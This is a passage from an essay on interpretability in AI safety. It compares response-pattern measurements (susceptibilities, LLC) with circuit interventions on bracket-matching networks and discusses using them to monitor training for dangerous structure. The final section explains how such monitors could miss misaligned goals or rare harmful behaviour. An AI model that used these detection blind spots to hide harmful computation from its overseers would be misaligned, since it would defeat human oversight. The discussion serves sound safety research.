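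Interventions aren't a perfect guide either. Using only strings of the training kind, Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention, at the end of a string, separated positions where closing brackets were ahead from positions where they weren't. Networks with such heads usually followed Nested on the left-out strings, so the attention patterns predicted behaviour on new inputs. Yet ablating these heads showed that some worked against the Nested rule. A pattern can therefore predict what a network will do without causing it. Interventions on familiar data can also be a poor guide to unfamiliar data, since an ablation's effect on ordinary strings correlated only weakly with its effect on the left-out ones.

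This suggests judging both ideas by their predictions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation, in which a mechanism might respond to gender directly or to profession as a stand-in for it. Repeated analyses are consistent with both readings. Only testing their different predictions on data outside the training distribution can show which is right.

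The parenthesis networks would make a good test. Researchers could measure susceptibilities only on strings like those used in training, without looking at any rejection rates, and predict how each of the 270 networks will treat the left-out strings. If their predictions were better than those Li and colleagues made from attention patterns, and especially if they identified the networks that use only the first symbol, that would be strong evidence that response patterns capture what matters about a computation. The stricter view would gain support if interventions showed that two networks with nearly identical response matrices used different variables, and the networks then behaved differently on new strings. Wang and Murfet measured the responses of 30 of these networks, but they already knew the rejection rates.

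Until someone runs such a test, the circuit standard seems the right one for judging what a structure computes, because it at least requires an answer that could be false. Response patterns look more useful for deciding where to apply that standard.

### Watching for dangerous structure

Knowing where a change occurred is still very useful to someone monitoring a training run. Even Pythia-1B has far too many combinations of component and checkpoint to study by hand. A measurement that narrows the search to a few heads, one kind of text and one stretch of training makes a careful investigation possible. That investigation remains necessary because a harmful computation and a harmless one could be in the same component and respond to the same data.

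In an example from *Patterning*, an agent in a maze is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which is often in the corner. The agent might learn to go to the cheese or to go to the corner. If the cheese was always in the corner during training, both goals would produce the same behaviour, and the same part of the network might well handle either one. Moving the cheese would show which goal the agent learned, but we know to move it only because we have already thought of the corner as a possible goal.

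The size of the coefficient doesn't indicate which goal the agent has. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that, because of the trade-off between loss and LLC described earlier, a simple, misaligned solution may be favoured over a complex, aligned one even if it fits the data slightly worse. If the simple solution's loss is higher by 0.001 and its LLC is lower by 5, a Bayesian learner would favour it with 10,000 examples but not with 100,000. This is a reason to care about complexity during training, but the theory doesn't imply that harmful solutions are generally the simpler ones, so a low LLC is not a warning sign in itself.

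Wang and Murfet suggest using susceptibilities to prevent bad structure from forming, for instance by requiring that no component respond to patterns of deception in the data. They present this as a prospect. The requirement looks too broad, because a network that recognises scams or follows the plot of a crime novel also has to respond to deception. A component that helps with these tasks could have much the same susceptibilities as one that helps the network deceive. Their bracket experiment avoided this problem because they already had networks of both kinds to compare. Doing the same for a dangerous capability would require a network known to have it.

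More seriously, both measurements could miss a harmful behaviour that appears only in unusual situations, unless the probe data happened to include them. The networks that looked only at the first symbol followed a rule that had no detectable effect on strings like those in the training data. If changing the weights behind such a rule doesn't change the loss on the data used for the measurement, those weights add nothing to the coefficient and produce little response. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that nothing dangerous has formed.
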